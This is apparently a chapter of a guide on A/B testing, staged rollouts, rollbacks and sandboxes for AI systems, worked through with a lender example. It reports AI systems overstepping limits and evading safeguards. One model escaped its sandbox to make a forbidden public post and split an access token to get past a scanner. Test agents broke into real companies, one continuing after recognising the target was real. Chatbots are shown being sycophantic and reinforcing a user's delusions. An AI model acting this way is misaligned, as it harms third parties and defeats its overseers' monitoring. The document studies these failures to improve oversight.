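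No guardrail metric covered sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a sycophancy test in 2022. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's review, the software developer Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its evaluations and A/B tests over its hands-on testers. He is right in this case, although a firm that let testers veto any release would need a way to check how often their instincts are wrong.

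An average sycophancy score might not have been enough either. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour by its own chatbot in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and singled out both subjects as exceptions, according to figures Willison quoted in 2026. A guardrail based on the average across all conversations could miss a large rise in those two subjects.

OpenAI had enough users to detect even rare harm. It later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% takes about 124,000 users per arm. The two arms together would include about 250,000 people, or 0.05% of the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week. The test would detect the rise only if someone looked for the signs. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers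 cannot yet separate delusions that chatbots cause from those that would have occurred anyway. Random assignment could help separate them, since each arm would contain about the same share of vulnerable people.

### Whether the new release rules worked

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to the release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers in some cases. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

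Later models are less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-5's main model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the company also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5 may have learned partly to score well with the grader.

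Independent tests gave similar results. Nicholls and colleagues gave five models the same 116-turn conversation with a fictional user who was becoming convinced that reality is a computer simulation, and human raters judged what each model wrote next. GPT-5.2 Instant was among the two safest models and GPT-4o among the three riskiest. However, the study used the original GPT-4o from May 2024, so the result does not directly measure recovery from the April 2025 update. *DelusionEval* (2026) found that the rate at which models attached grand significance to users' ideas fell from 45.1% for GPT-4o to 6.7% for GPT-5.4, while the rate of positive affirmation fell only from 88.6% to 61.7%.

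Improvement was slower in long conversations. In September 2025, the month after OpenAI reported its large fall in sycophancy, Nicholls and colleagues created their 116 turns by having a researcher play the vulnerable user in ordinary ChatGPT, with GPT-5 Instant replying. By the end, the model had adopted the name "Anima", claimed to be conscious and was helping the user keep a log of evidence for the simulation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which analysed 391,000 messages from people's real chats, also found sycophancy in GPT-5 but had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o.

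This does not show that the release rules caused the improvement, because OpenAI changed its training at the same time. A better test is what the company does when its evidence conflicts again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes such a case. In long simulated conversations designed to provoke failures, the new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. OpenAI launched it anyway, explaining that undesirable responses had not increased in online experiments and that it would investigate why the results differed.

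As in the April 2025 decision, a favourable live test outweighed a warning from another source. This time, however, OpenAI had a test for the harm, looked for the same harm among live users and published the conflicting results. The simulated users were also deliberately difficult, so the live result may be a better guide to everyday use. But OpenAI reported finding no increase without saying how large an increase the experiment could have detected. If one reply in 10,000 were undesirable, detecting a 50% rise would take about 640,000 replies per arm, and more if many came from the same people. Without knowing what size of increase the live test could detect, outsiders cannot tell whether it was sensitive enough to outweigh the warning. Georgetown Law had raised a similar problem in July 2025, noting that OpenAI had not disclosed its release thresholds or arranged independent verification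 of its fixes.

Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 ChatGPT's head told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that a first attempt in August 2025 had failed because users protested. Such protests are to be expected for a model that did so well on user preference.

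### Testing on customers, patients and employees

People in an A/B test rarely know they are in one. The ethical problem is smallest when the firm could reasonably offer either version to everyone and does not know which is better. It is hard to defend assigning people to a version the firm already believes is worse for them.

Asking every applicant for consent respects their choice but changes who is in the sample. OpenAI's planned alpha phase has this weakness, since people who volunteer to try a new chatbot are probably not the people it is most likely to harm. For a low-risk test, the lender could tell applicants that it compares versions of its software, let them opt out, and record how many do. Medicine is stricter, and in US federally regulated research an ethics board can waive consent only under set conditions, including that the study poses minimal risk and could not practicably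 be done without the waiver.

Random assignment gives everyone the same chance of getting the better treatment, but only some people get it. The lender can repair some of the damage by reassessing applicants whom officers refused in the losing arm and offering loans to those who would have qualified in the other. It should also tell people if a test exposed them to a serious fault. Georgetown Law asked whether and how OpenAI had notified users who received the sycophantic replies.

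Employees are less free than customers to refuse a test, because their manager may be the one asking. The lender should promise officers not to use test results in pay or dismissal decisions, and officers should be able to raise concerns about a version without leaving the test.

Researchers disagree about whether the public dislikes experiments as such. In *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital wants doctors to follow safety precautions and can print them on staff badges or posters. Participants often found it acceptable to introduce either one for everyone without a test, but inappropriate to assign patients at random to find out which works better.

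Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) reached a different conclusion in *Critical Condition*. In their six studies of corporate experiments, people who found every policy in a test acceptable also accepted the test, even if it involved deception or lacked consent. People who disliked one of the policies objected less to the experiment than to that policy. On this view, people who seem averse to an experiment are reacting to the least acceptable policy in it.

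The two groups had compared ratings in different ways, and an average can hide people who approve of both policies but object to the test. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to Experiments Even While Approving of the Policies or Treatments They Compare*, therefore asked the same people about the policies and the experiment. Across five studies with 1,955 participants, many disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies. So the aversion seems real for some people, though these were reactions to short written scenarios and are weak evidence of how often actual customers would complain. The lender should expect some objections even to a harmless test, and can answer them by explaining that the alternative is to give everyone an untested version.

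## How should a rollout be staged, and what should stop it?

A version that wins its A/B test has still handled only a few months of cases. If a firm then switches everyone to it at once, everyone is exposed to any failure the test was too small to find. A staged rollout limits how many people such a failure can affect.

### More people, or more freedom to act

A rollout can expand by affecting more people or by letting the system do more unaided. The system might only make suggestions, act after a person approves, or act alone. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance for AI agents that change software projects, uses finer steps. The agent first writes reports, then previews its changes, then makes them in a technical sandbox, separate from live use, and finally makes them for real. A preview is enough to test the agent's judgement, but testing how it carries out the changes requires the sandbox.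 A preview could show the lender that a payment is correct, but not that the system would send it twice after a network fault.

The lender should expand the rollout one change at a time. If it gave all 30 officers the system and let the system approve loans alone in the same month, and complaints then rose, it couldn't tell which change had caused the rise. The plan below is an illustration, and another lender would need different limits.

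| What the system may do | Applications | Condition for starting | Shortest observation | Pause if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Those of 5 officers, about 1,670 a month | Shadow run met its thresholds | 1 month | The error score explained below reaches 20 |
| Suggest | All 10,000 a month | A month without a pause | 3 months | Officers catch fewer than half of the month's 100 planted errors |
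| Prepare the decision, letter and payment for an officer to approve | Those of 5 officers, later all | Payments and letters work on dummy accounts | 3 months | The same, or any payment goes out without approval |
| Approve small loans alone | A random 500 a month | No serious error in 3,000 reviewed small-loan approvals | 6 months | The error score reaches 20, or complaints pass 1.5% |
| Approve small loans alone | All that qualify, about 3,000 a month | Early missed payments no worse than on officers' small loans, within a set margin | Permanent | The same |

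The head of credit risk could hold the authority to pause the system at every stage, with a deputy covering nights and holidays.

### How much a clean stage proves

Suppose a stage ends without a serious failure. The formula that gave the rarest failure a replay can detect also gives the highest failure rate that a clean stage still allows. At a rate of $p$, the chance of a clean run of $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

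$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 .$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases without a serious failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures a month at 10,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

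So after 500 clean cases, the lender could still face 60 serious failures a month at full volume. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 60%, the failure rate could be as high as 1% even when all 500 cases appear clean, which would mean 100 failures a month.

Independence is harder to judge. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove employees and their guests on freeways for more than a year before offering selected public trips there in November 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. The following spring, its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 13 such events (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Twelve of them happened on just two days, five in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area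 on 18 May.

This clustering suggests that cars with the same software made the same mistake when they met the same kind of closure. Thousands of rides on open freeways are no evidence of how the cars handle construction zones. For the risk of failure in those zones, $n$ is the number of different closures the cars have met, and 100 closures without a failure would still allow a failure rate of 3%.

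### Stopping before the stage ends

The lender should count errors throughout each stage, not just at the end. But repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, as they do in an A/B test. Sequential monitoring uses stopping rules that account for this.

Say the lender tolerates serious errors in 1% of decisions and considers 3% unacceptable. Reviewers check decisions in the order they were made and keep a score, which starts at 1. A serious error multiplies the score by 3 (0.03 divided by 0.01), and a sound decision multiplies it by about 0.98 (0.97 divided by 0.99). After $n$ decisions with $k$ errors, the score is

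$$S = 3^{k}\left(\frac{0.97}{0.99}\right)^{n-k} .$$

The lender pauses the system when the score reaches 20. If the true error rate is 1% or lower, the chance of it ever pausing the system is at most one in 20, however often it checks the score. Three errors in the first 17 decisions would trigger a pause, as would four in the first 72 or five in the first 127. If the true rate is 3%, the pause comes after about 260 decisions on average.

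Some failures, such as a payment to a stranger's account, should stop a stage the first time they happen. For more common failures, the limit should be a rate, because counts rise as the service grows. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

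No score can include harm that has not appeared yet. Suppose the lender uses the system for 5% of its loans in the first month, 25% in the second and all of them from the third, and defaults show up six months after approval. By the time the lender knows how the first month's 300 loans turned out, it has made 31,800 loans with the system. If the system raises the default rate from 5% to 6%, those loans will include 318 extra defaults. Only three of these would be among the first 300 loans, far too few to notice.

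If the lender stayed at 25% until then, it would have made 9,300 loans and caused 93 extra defaults. It could also use missed first payments as an early signal, as in the A/B test. After the last stage, it can keep withholding the recommendation in a random 5% of applications, so that it still has a comparison group when the slow results arrive.

### Why later stages are not a fair comparison

Comparing a system's results from one stage to the next can mislead, because the people in each stage usually differ. Waymo offered freeway trips to its employees and their guests, and then to customers who had opted in to new features, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Such customers may be more forgiving than the public. The season also changes, and people who borrow in December may repay differently from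 those who borrow in March. The system itself changes too. Waymo changed its software in June 2026, so comparing its cars in May and July would also mean comparing two versions of the software.

The lender can deal with much of this by drawing lots for the order in which officers start. Five officers begin each month, so in the third month 15 have the system and 15 are waiting. Suppose borrowers missed the first payment on 4% of loans before the rollout, and now miss it on 3% of loans handled by officers with the system. If the rate is also 3% for officers still waiting, the system probably did not cause the fall. Researchers call this design a stepped-wedge trial.

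Even when the lender draws lots, the supplier can still change the system. If an update arrives in the fourth month, comparisons within each month remain fair, but the later ones test a different version. The comparison also ends once every officer has the system. If some officers could spot trouble sooner, the lender may want to pick the first five for their experience. It can then leave them out of the comparison and draw lots for the rest.

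### What a rollback can and cannot undo

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update crashed millions of devices in those 78 minutes (The Hacker News, 2024). It contained a detection rule that used a 21st data field, but the software on the computers supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because their rules accepted any value in the 21st field.

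CrowdStrike released its main software in stages. Its own staff received each new version first, then early adopters, and other customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it classed detection rules as configuration data and did not stage them. CrowdStrike says it trusted the update partly because four earlier ones of the same type had worked. Four successes are weak evidence, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% (the exact 95% upper bound, $1-0.05^{1/4}$).

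The faulty update was not an AI model, but AI systems also have parts that look like mere settings, such as prompts and approval thresholds. Changing one of these can affect the lender's decisions as much as a new model can, so the change should go through the same stages.

If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of computers and waited an hour, it could have spared most of the others. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the process it has since adopted. A small "canary" group gets each update first, and the company then widens the release ring by ring, collecting data for a set time before each step. Customers can also choose when and where they take these updates. Delay has a price, since the rules exist to catch new attacks quickly. But an hour's wait is short compared with the repairs, as about 1% of the usual computers were still offline ten days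 later. (CrowdStrike adds that the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.)

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. Similarly, the lender can switch off its system in a minute but will still hold every bad loan the system has approved. The earlier version the lender returns to may also have faults, as OpenAI found when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update.

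Rollbacks can also fail. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested software upgrades on simulated robots over six rounds. When the robots switched to each new version immediately, they completed 72.9% of their tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With sandbox tests, shadow runs and monitoring, they completed 67.4% and had no unsafe activations. But when a new version's behaviour drifted after activation, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of cases. These results come from simulations run by the people who designed the method, so real systems may do better or worse.

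The lender should therefore rehearse a rollback by switching the system off on an ordinary morning, timing how long the officers take to resume work without it, and checking that no application gets lost. The rehearsal may reveal a staffing problem. Once the system approves 3,000 small loans a month on its own, 21 officers can handle the other 7,000 applications at the usual 333 each. If the lender has let the other nine officers go, a rollback gives each remaining officer 476 files a month. At 20 minutes a file, that is more than seven and a half hours of checking every working day, which might deter the lender from switching the system off.

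A firm often needs to withdraw only part of a system. When flooded roads proved dangerous for Waymo's cars, the company changed its maps and weather rules to keep the cars away from the riskiest roads while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA (2026). The lender could likewise stop automatic approvals for one type of loan and keep them for the rest.

### Starting again after a pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause in the internal use of a new model that could work alone for very long periods. The company had allowed only limited, monitored use, but the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. In one exercise, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and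 then made the public submission.

OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record entries built on it. Restricting a system to a few users therefore does not limit its effects to them if the system can reach the outside world. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a digital key. The model split the token in two and reassembled it later so that the scanner would not recognise it.

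OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and built a monitor that follows the whole task, since each step can look harmless on its own. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, with monitoring still in place.

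This is a sensible sequence, but OpenAI gives no figures for it. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks between the restart and its post of 20 July 2026. If those weeks included 300 independent long sessions, the true rate of serious circumvention could still be as high as one in every 100 sessions, by the rule of three. OpenAI's severity ratings are also questionable. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. A firm should rate such a near miss by the harm it could have done.

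OpenAI also lets the user decide whether to continue after the monitor pauses a session. That may be practical for false alarms, but the user wants the task finished. At the lender, someone else should make that decision when the alarm is serious.

Waymo's experience shows how hard it can be to know whether a fix has worked. Its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving the day after the seven Bay Area events. According to NHTSA, the company began installing new software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June. In November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from freeways on 11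 November because the problem had recurred after Waymo's corrections.

Waymo then halted freeway service across the US. It filed another recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Federal investigators were also asking whether an earlier update had stopped its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

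Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, and pausing a service can do harm if its riders then travel with more dangerous human drivers. But a low overall crash rate doesn't show that people working in closed lanes are safe. After a pause, the firm needs evidence about the specific failure that caused it. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1% of closures, Waymo would need them to encounter about 300 different closures without entering any. Its summer recall filing describes the software changes but gives no such count. The state now requires evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

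### Introducing the rules in stages

A governance rule can also do harm, for example by delaying good decisions or overloading reviewers. OpenAI deliberately made its first monitor cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less. Before enforcing a rule, a firm can find many of these problems by logging what the rule would have done and comparing that with what happened.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes software that does this for AI agents. The software checks each action an agent proposes against the firm's rules, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. Before a new set of rules takes effect, the firm can run it on earlier cases and list the actions it would newly allow, review or block. The newly allowed actions deserve special attention because the change removes a protection.

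Suppose the lender wants a second officer to check every refusal where the system had recommended approval. During a month of logging, the rule would have applied to 500 refusals. Senior officers examine a random 100 of them and find eight wrong. That suggests about 40 wrong refusals a month, though anything from 18 to 76 is plausible. Checking all 500 would take 167 hours, or about four hours for each wrong refusal found. If six of the eight were among the 200 of those applications with the highest scores, checking only those 200 would find about 30 wrong refusals in 67 hours. The lender might start with this narrower rule, for a few officers. It should also reopen the eight applications that were wrongly refused.

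The lender has to save the rule's result when the officer decides. GitHub gives similar advice for agents' predictions and warns against reconstructing them from logs later. It also advises recording who or what made each later correction, because an automatic edit does not prove that the original decision was wrong.

Logging can expose a rule that is too strict. In Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' tests on 60,000 artificial cases, their software never allowed an action it should have stopped. But on 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation, it was more cautious than the two people who judged them. A log can't show how staff will respond once the rule is in force, though. Officers who dislike the second check might start refusing fewer people just to avoid it.

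For some rules, even a month of logging before enforcement is too long. If the lender wants to block payments to accounts that don't match the applicant's name, it should enforce the rule from the first day and use the log to find the people it wrongly blocks.

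## What do sandboxes protect, and what do they teach?

Some failures are too serious to risk even with the few people in the first stage of a rollout. A firm can look for such failures in a technical sandbox, where mistakes should not affect anyone. A regulatory sandbox often involves real customers, so it needs other protections.

### Building a technical sandbox

Suppose the lender wants an AI agent to issue payments and write to applicants. Before any officer works with the agent, engineers run it on machines that have no connection to the internet or the lender's network. If the supplier hosts the AI model, the engineers open only one connection, to the model. They also keep real passwords off these machines.

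The agent needs applications to process, and the lender can either copy real files or invent them (synthetic data). Copies contain the gaps and oddities of real applications, but also real people's salaries and addresses, which could leak. Removing the names may not be enough, since an employer, a postcode and a date of birth can together identify someone.

Invented files avoid this problem but may include too few of the hardest cases. Suppose 10% of the lender's applicants have low incomes, 10% have large debts, and half of the low-income applicants also have large debts. Then 5% of real applicants have both. Software that draws income and debt independently will give both to only about 1% of its invented applicants, so a test on 10,000 invented files would include about 100 of these applicants instead of 500.

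The agent also needs something to act on, such as an imitation payment service that accepts instructions and replies as the bank would. The imitation should sometimes fail as the bank's service does, or the test can't reveal faults such as the agent paying twice after a lost connection. OpenAI found when it replayed coding sessions that convincing imitations require a lot of recorded detail.

Finally, the engineers log every action and keep the log where the agent can't change it. Three US agencies published voluntary practices for such tests in October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies suggest planting "canaries", decoys that an agent would touch only if it had left its permitted area.

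Greater realism often makes a sandbox less safe. In tests of cyberattack skills, for example, a model without internet access may seem less dangerous than it is, because real attackers use the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, therefore gave agents internet access. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work about two months later, with monitoring during each run and tighter limits on internet access.

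### Test agents that reached real organisations

The institute had opened the connection on purpose. In a larger group of incidents in 2026, the developers believed there was no connection.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. All three involved test environments built by Irregular, a contractor that several AI developers use for such tests.

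In these exercises, a model has to find a piece of information by breaking into a fictional organisation's computers. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Each time, it identified the system as real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

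The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, which has agreed to investigate independently. The transcripts showed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, so at least one test had an open connection six months before anyone noticed the fault. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Other developers had the same problem. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Irregular told Meta that one of Meta's models had exploited a weakness in an outside company's service during a test. The model also altered the company's internal environment, according to press reports cited in *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems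 in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, and that the four companies, including OpenAI, made separate announcements over seven weeks.

Irregular says that all these disclosures concern one underlying issue. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario, for which staff had invented a company name without realising that it matched a real web domain. But Anthropic reports a different scenario in each of its first three incidents, and only one involved a shared name. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests. This broader explanation fits Anthropic's account better. It also changes what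 needs fixing, because withdrawing one scenario would not protect the others if they lacked the same controls.

### Who checks that a test is isolated?

Anthropic and Irregular both list checks that might have prevented the break-ins. Nobody had tested all the possible connections before the runs began or watched the runs closely enough in real time to stop them, and the later review of transcripts was too thin. Irregular had checked its invented company name when it built the scenario, but now plans to repeat such checks before each run because someone can register a new domain at any time. It also plans to agree each test's setup with its customers in writing. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

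Testing the connection would have been a better way to find the fault than reading more transcripts. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing one. Automatic alarms are difficult too, because almost everything a model does in a cyberattack test looks like an attack. But the connection was open whether or not a model used it, so a single attempt to reach the internet before the test could have exposed the fault.

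The instructions also made things worse. Telling a model that it has no internet access gives it a reason to treat any real system it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write boundaries as orders ("You should not access the internet") and to list what the model may access. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution inside the sandbox, because an agent that can't reach its target often looks for another way. These precautions are sensible, but a model may disobey an order. The Australian government, in *Securing AI testing environments*, advises against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

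Responsibility for the check is still unclear. Anthropic's new practices call for someone to verify the isolation before every evaluation, but that rule doesn't specify who. If the contractor does it alone, its staff may repeat the mistake they made in the setup. The US practices recommend independent auditors and call for senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a test starts or resumes. An auditor can judge whether the procedure is sound, but probably won't be there when someone changes a setting. A senior leader who signs a form without seeing a test result hasn't verified the isolation.

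The developer supplies the model and has the most reason to doubt the contractor's assurance, so it seems best placed to run the final check. Four developers used Irregular, and any one of them could have found the fault this way and warned the others.

The lender can apply the same rule when a supplier offers to test the payment agent in the supplier's own sandbox. From inside the sandbox, a lender employee who did not build it tries to reach a harmless computer that the lender owns, and the attempt must fail. The employee then tries again from a machine with internet access, and this attempt must succeed, because otherwise every sandbox would pass a broken check. The agent's test cannot start until both results are on file, and the employee must repeat both attempts after any change to the setup.

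The contract should cover faults discovered later. If the supplier finds out in three months that it set up some tests wrongly, the lender needs to know whether its own tests were among them. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that every test leave a "receipt", much as software teams record which version and configuration they released. Without a receipt, the lender might have to search every transcript, and such a search can easily miss something, as Anthropic's first attempt did.

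Some researchers want stricter rules for the whole industry. In an open letter, 499 signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask developers to keep models with cyberattack skills off the internet by default. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), they also want an international body to set containment standards and want organisations to record and publish failures. Common standards would help buyers compare contractors, though someone would still have to check each sandbox.

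### What a sandbox can teach about an agent

Constantin sees the Irregular breaches mainly as a failure to manage a supplier. Anthropic took a similar view in July, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. It later changed its mind, saying it had put too much weight on what the models claimed to believe.

Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident from the middle, changing the evidence the model saw. Given clearer signs that it was on the real internet, the model more readily admitted that it might do harm, but it still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The company concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. An isolated sandbox would have prevented the damage without correcting this behaviour.

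Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about the result because these models might behave better on the real internet, or might persuade themselves that it was a simulation too.

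Sandboxes are therefore better at showing what an agent can do than what it would do in live use. If the lender's agent sends a dummy payment to the wrong account, the lender has found a real weakness. The lender still needs payment limits and an officer's approval when the agent goes live, even if the agent never made that mistake in the sandbox.

### How a regulatory sandbox works

Regulatory sandboxes began in finance, where the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened one in 2016. The EU's AI Act sets out the procedure for AI sandboxes in some detail. The lender's scoring model would count as high-risk under the Act. If the lender had built the model itself, it could test the model as follows.

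1. The lender applies to the national authority, which has to publish its selection criteria and normally answers within three months.
2. The two sides agree a plan that covers the aims, methods, conditions and length of the test. If real applicants take part, the plan has to say how the lender will protect them.
3. The authority supervises the test and advises on risks. It can suspend the test if the lender can't reduce a serious risk enough.
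4. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the lender did, what happened and what both sides learned. The lender can use the report later as evidence that its system complies with the Act.
5. The lender remains liable for damage to other people throughout. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, though, the authorities won't fine it for breaching the Act.

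If the model wrongly refuses an applicant during the test, that person still goes without a loan. The lender should therefore tell applicants how to complain and have an officer review refusals.

The Act originally required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments moved that deadline to 2 August 2027, so the EU scheme has had little time to produce results. The table compares it with three others.

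| Scheme | What firms test | What participants or regulators learned | What the firm still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Mainly systems that are not yet on the market; Spain began early with 12 high-risk systems | Spain used its pilot to write practical guides to the Act's requirements | Complete the Act's normal conformity checks |
| FCA AI Live Testing | Tools close to live use in finance, such as help with debt, spending and complaints; NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first group | Before the tests, the FCA heard that firms struggled to move AI tools beyond proof of concept | Obey the FCA's existing rules |
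| AI Airlock, run by the UK medicines regulator | Medical AI, including a tool that predicts risk in chronic lung disease and one that drafts summaries of radiology reports | Manufacturers need clearer guidance on invented statements, on explanations for clinicians and on monitoring after release | Obtain the usual authorisation |
| Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox | Generative AI in real organisations, which work with specialist testing companies | Suitable test data are rarely available; checking only the final answer can miss errors in earlier steps | Comply with any law that applies to its product |

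Singapore's findings are the most useful for a firm planning its own tests. They come from a 2025 pilot that paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 testing companies. Many participants had to create test cases because their records did not contain the failures they feared. They also found that an AI model can help grade another model's answers, but people have to check the grader first. The scheme is voluntary and focuses more on testing methods than on supervision, so it produces little evidence about how a regulator should respond to a failure.

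The Airlock addresses that more directly. A tool that drafts radiology summaries might leave out a finding or invent one, and the regulator has to decide how a manufacturer should measure each kind of error. Working through actual products can expose gaps in the guidance that a written consultation would not. But the regulator cannot tell from a handful of products how common a problem is across the market.

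### What the evidence on fintech sandboxes shows

The strongest statistical evidence is about fundraising. In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering the FCA's original sandbox than comparable companies that had not entered. The entrants' probability of raising any capital also rose by about half.

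Simply comparing accepted and rejected companies would be misleading, because the regulator tries to choose promising ones. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants are strong companies with an 80% chance of finding investors, and the other 70 have a 20% chance. If the regulator admits only the strong 30, they will be four times as likely as the rejected companies to find investors, even if the sandbox has no effect. Cornelli and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing companies that entered earlier with those that entered later, since the regulator had chosen both groups. Their result is therefore fairly good evidence that entry helped companies attract investors.

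Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, argues that extra capital does not show whether regulation is good or whether the public benefits. Investors may pay more for a company because the regulator has looked at it closely, or because they wrongly assume the regulator has approved it. They may also expect it to profit from a product that harms customers. Allen is right on this point, because the funding figures look the same in each case.

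Defenders reply that regulators learn things from sandboxes that they could not learn from reading applications. This is plausible, and Spain's guides and the Airlock's questions about guidance offer some support for it. But firms can ignore the guidance a regulator publishes, and the regulator might have written it without a sandbox.

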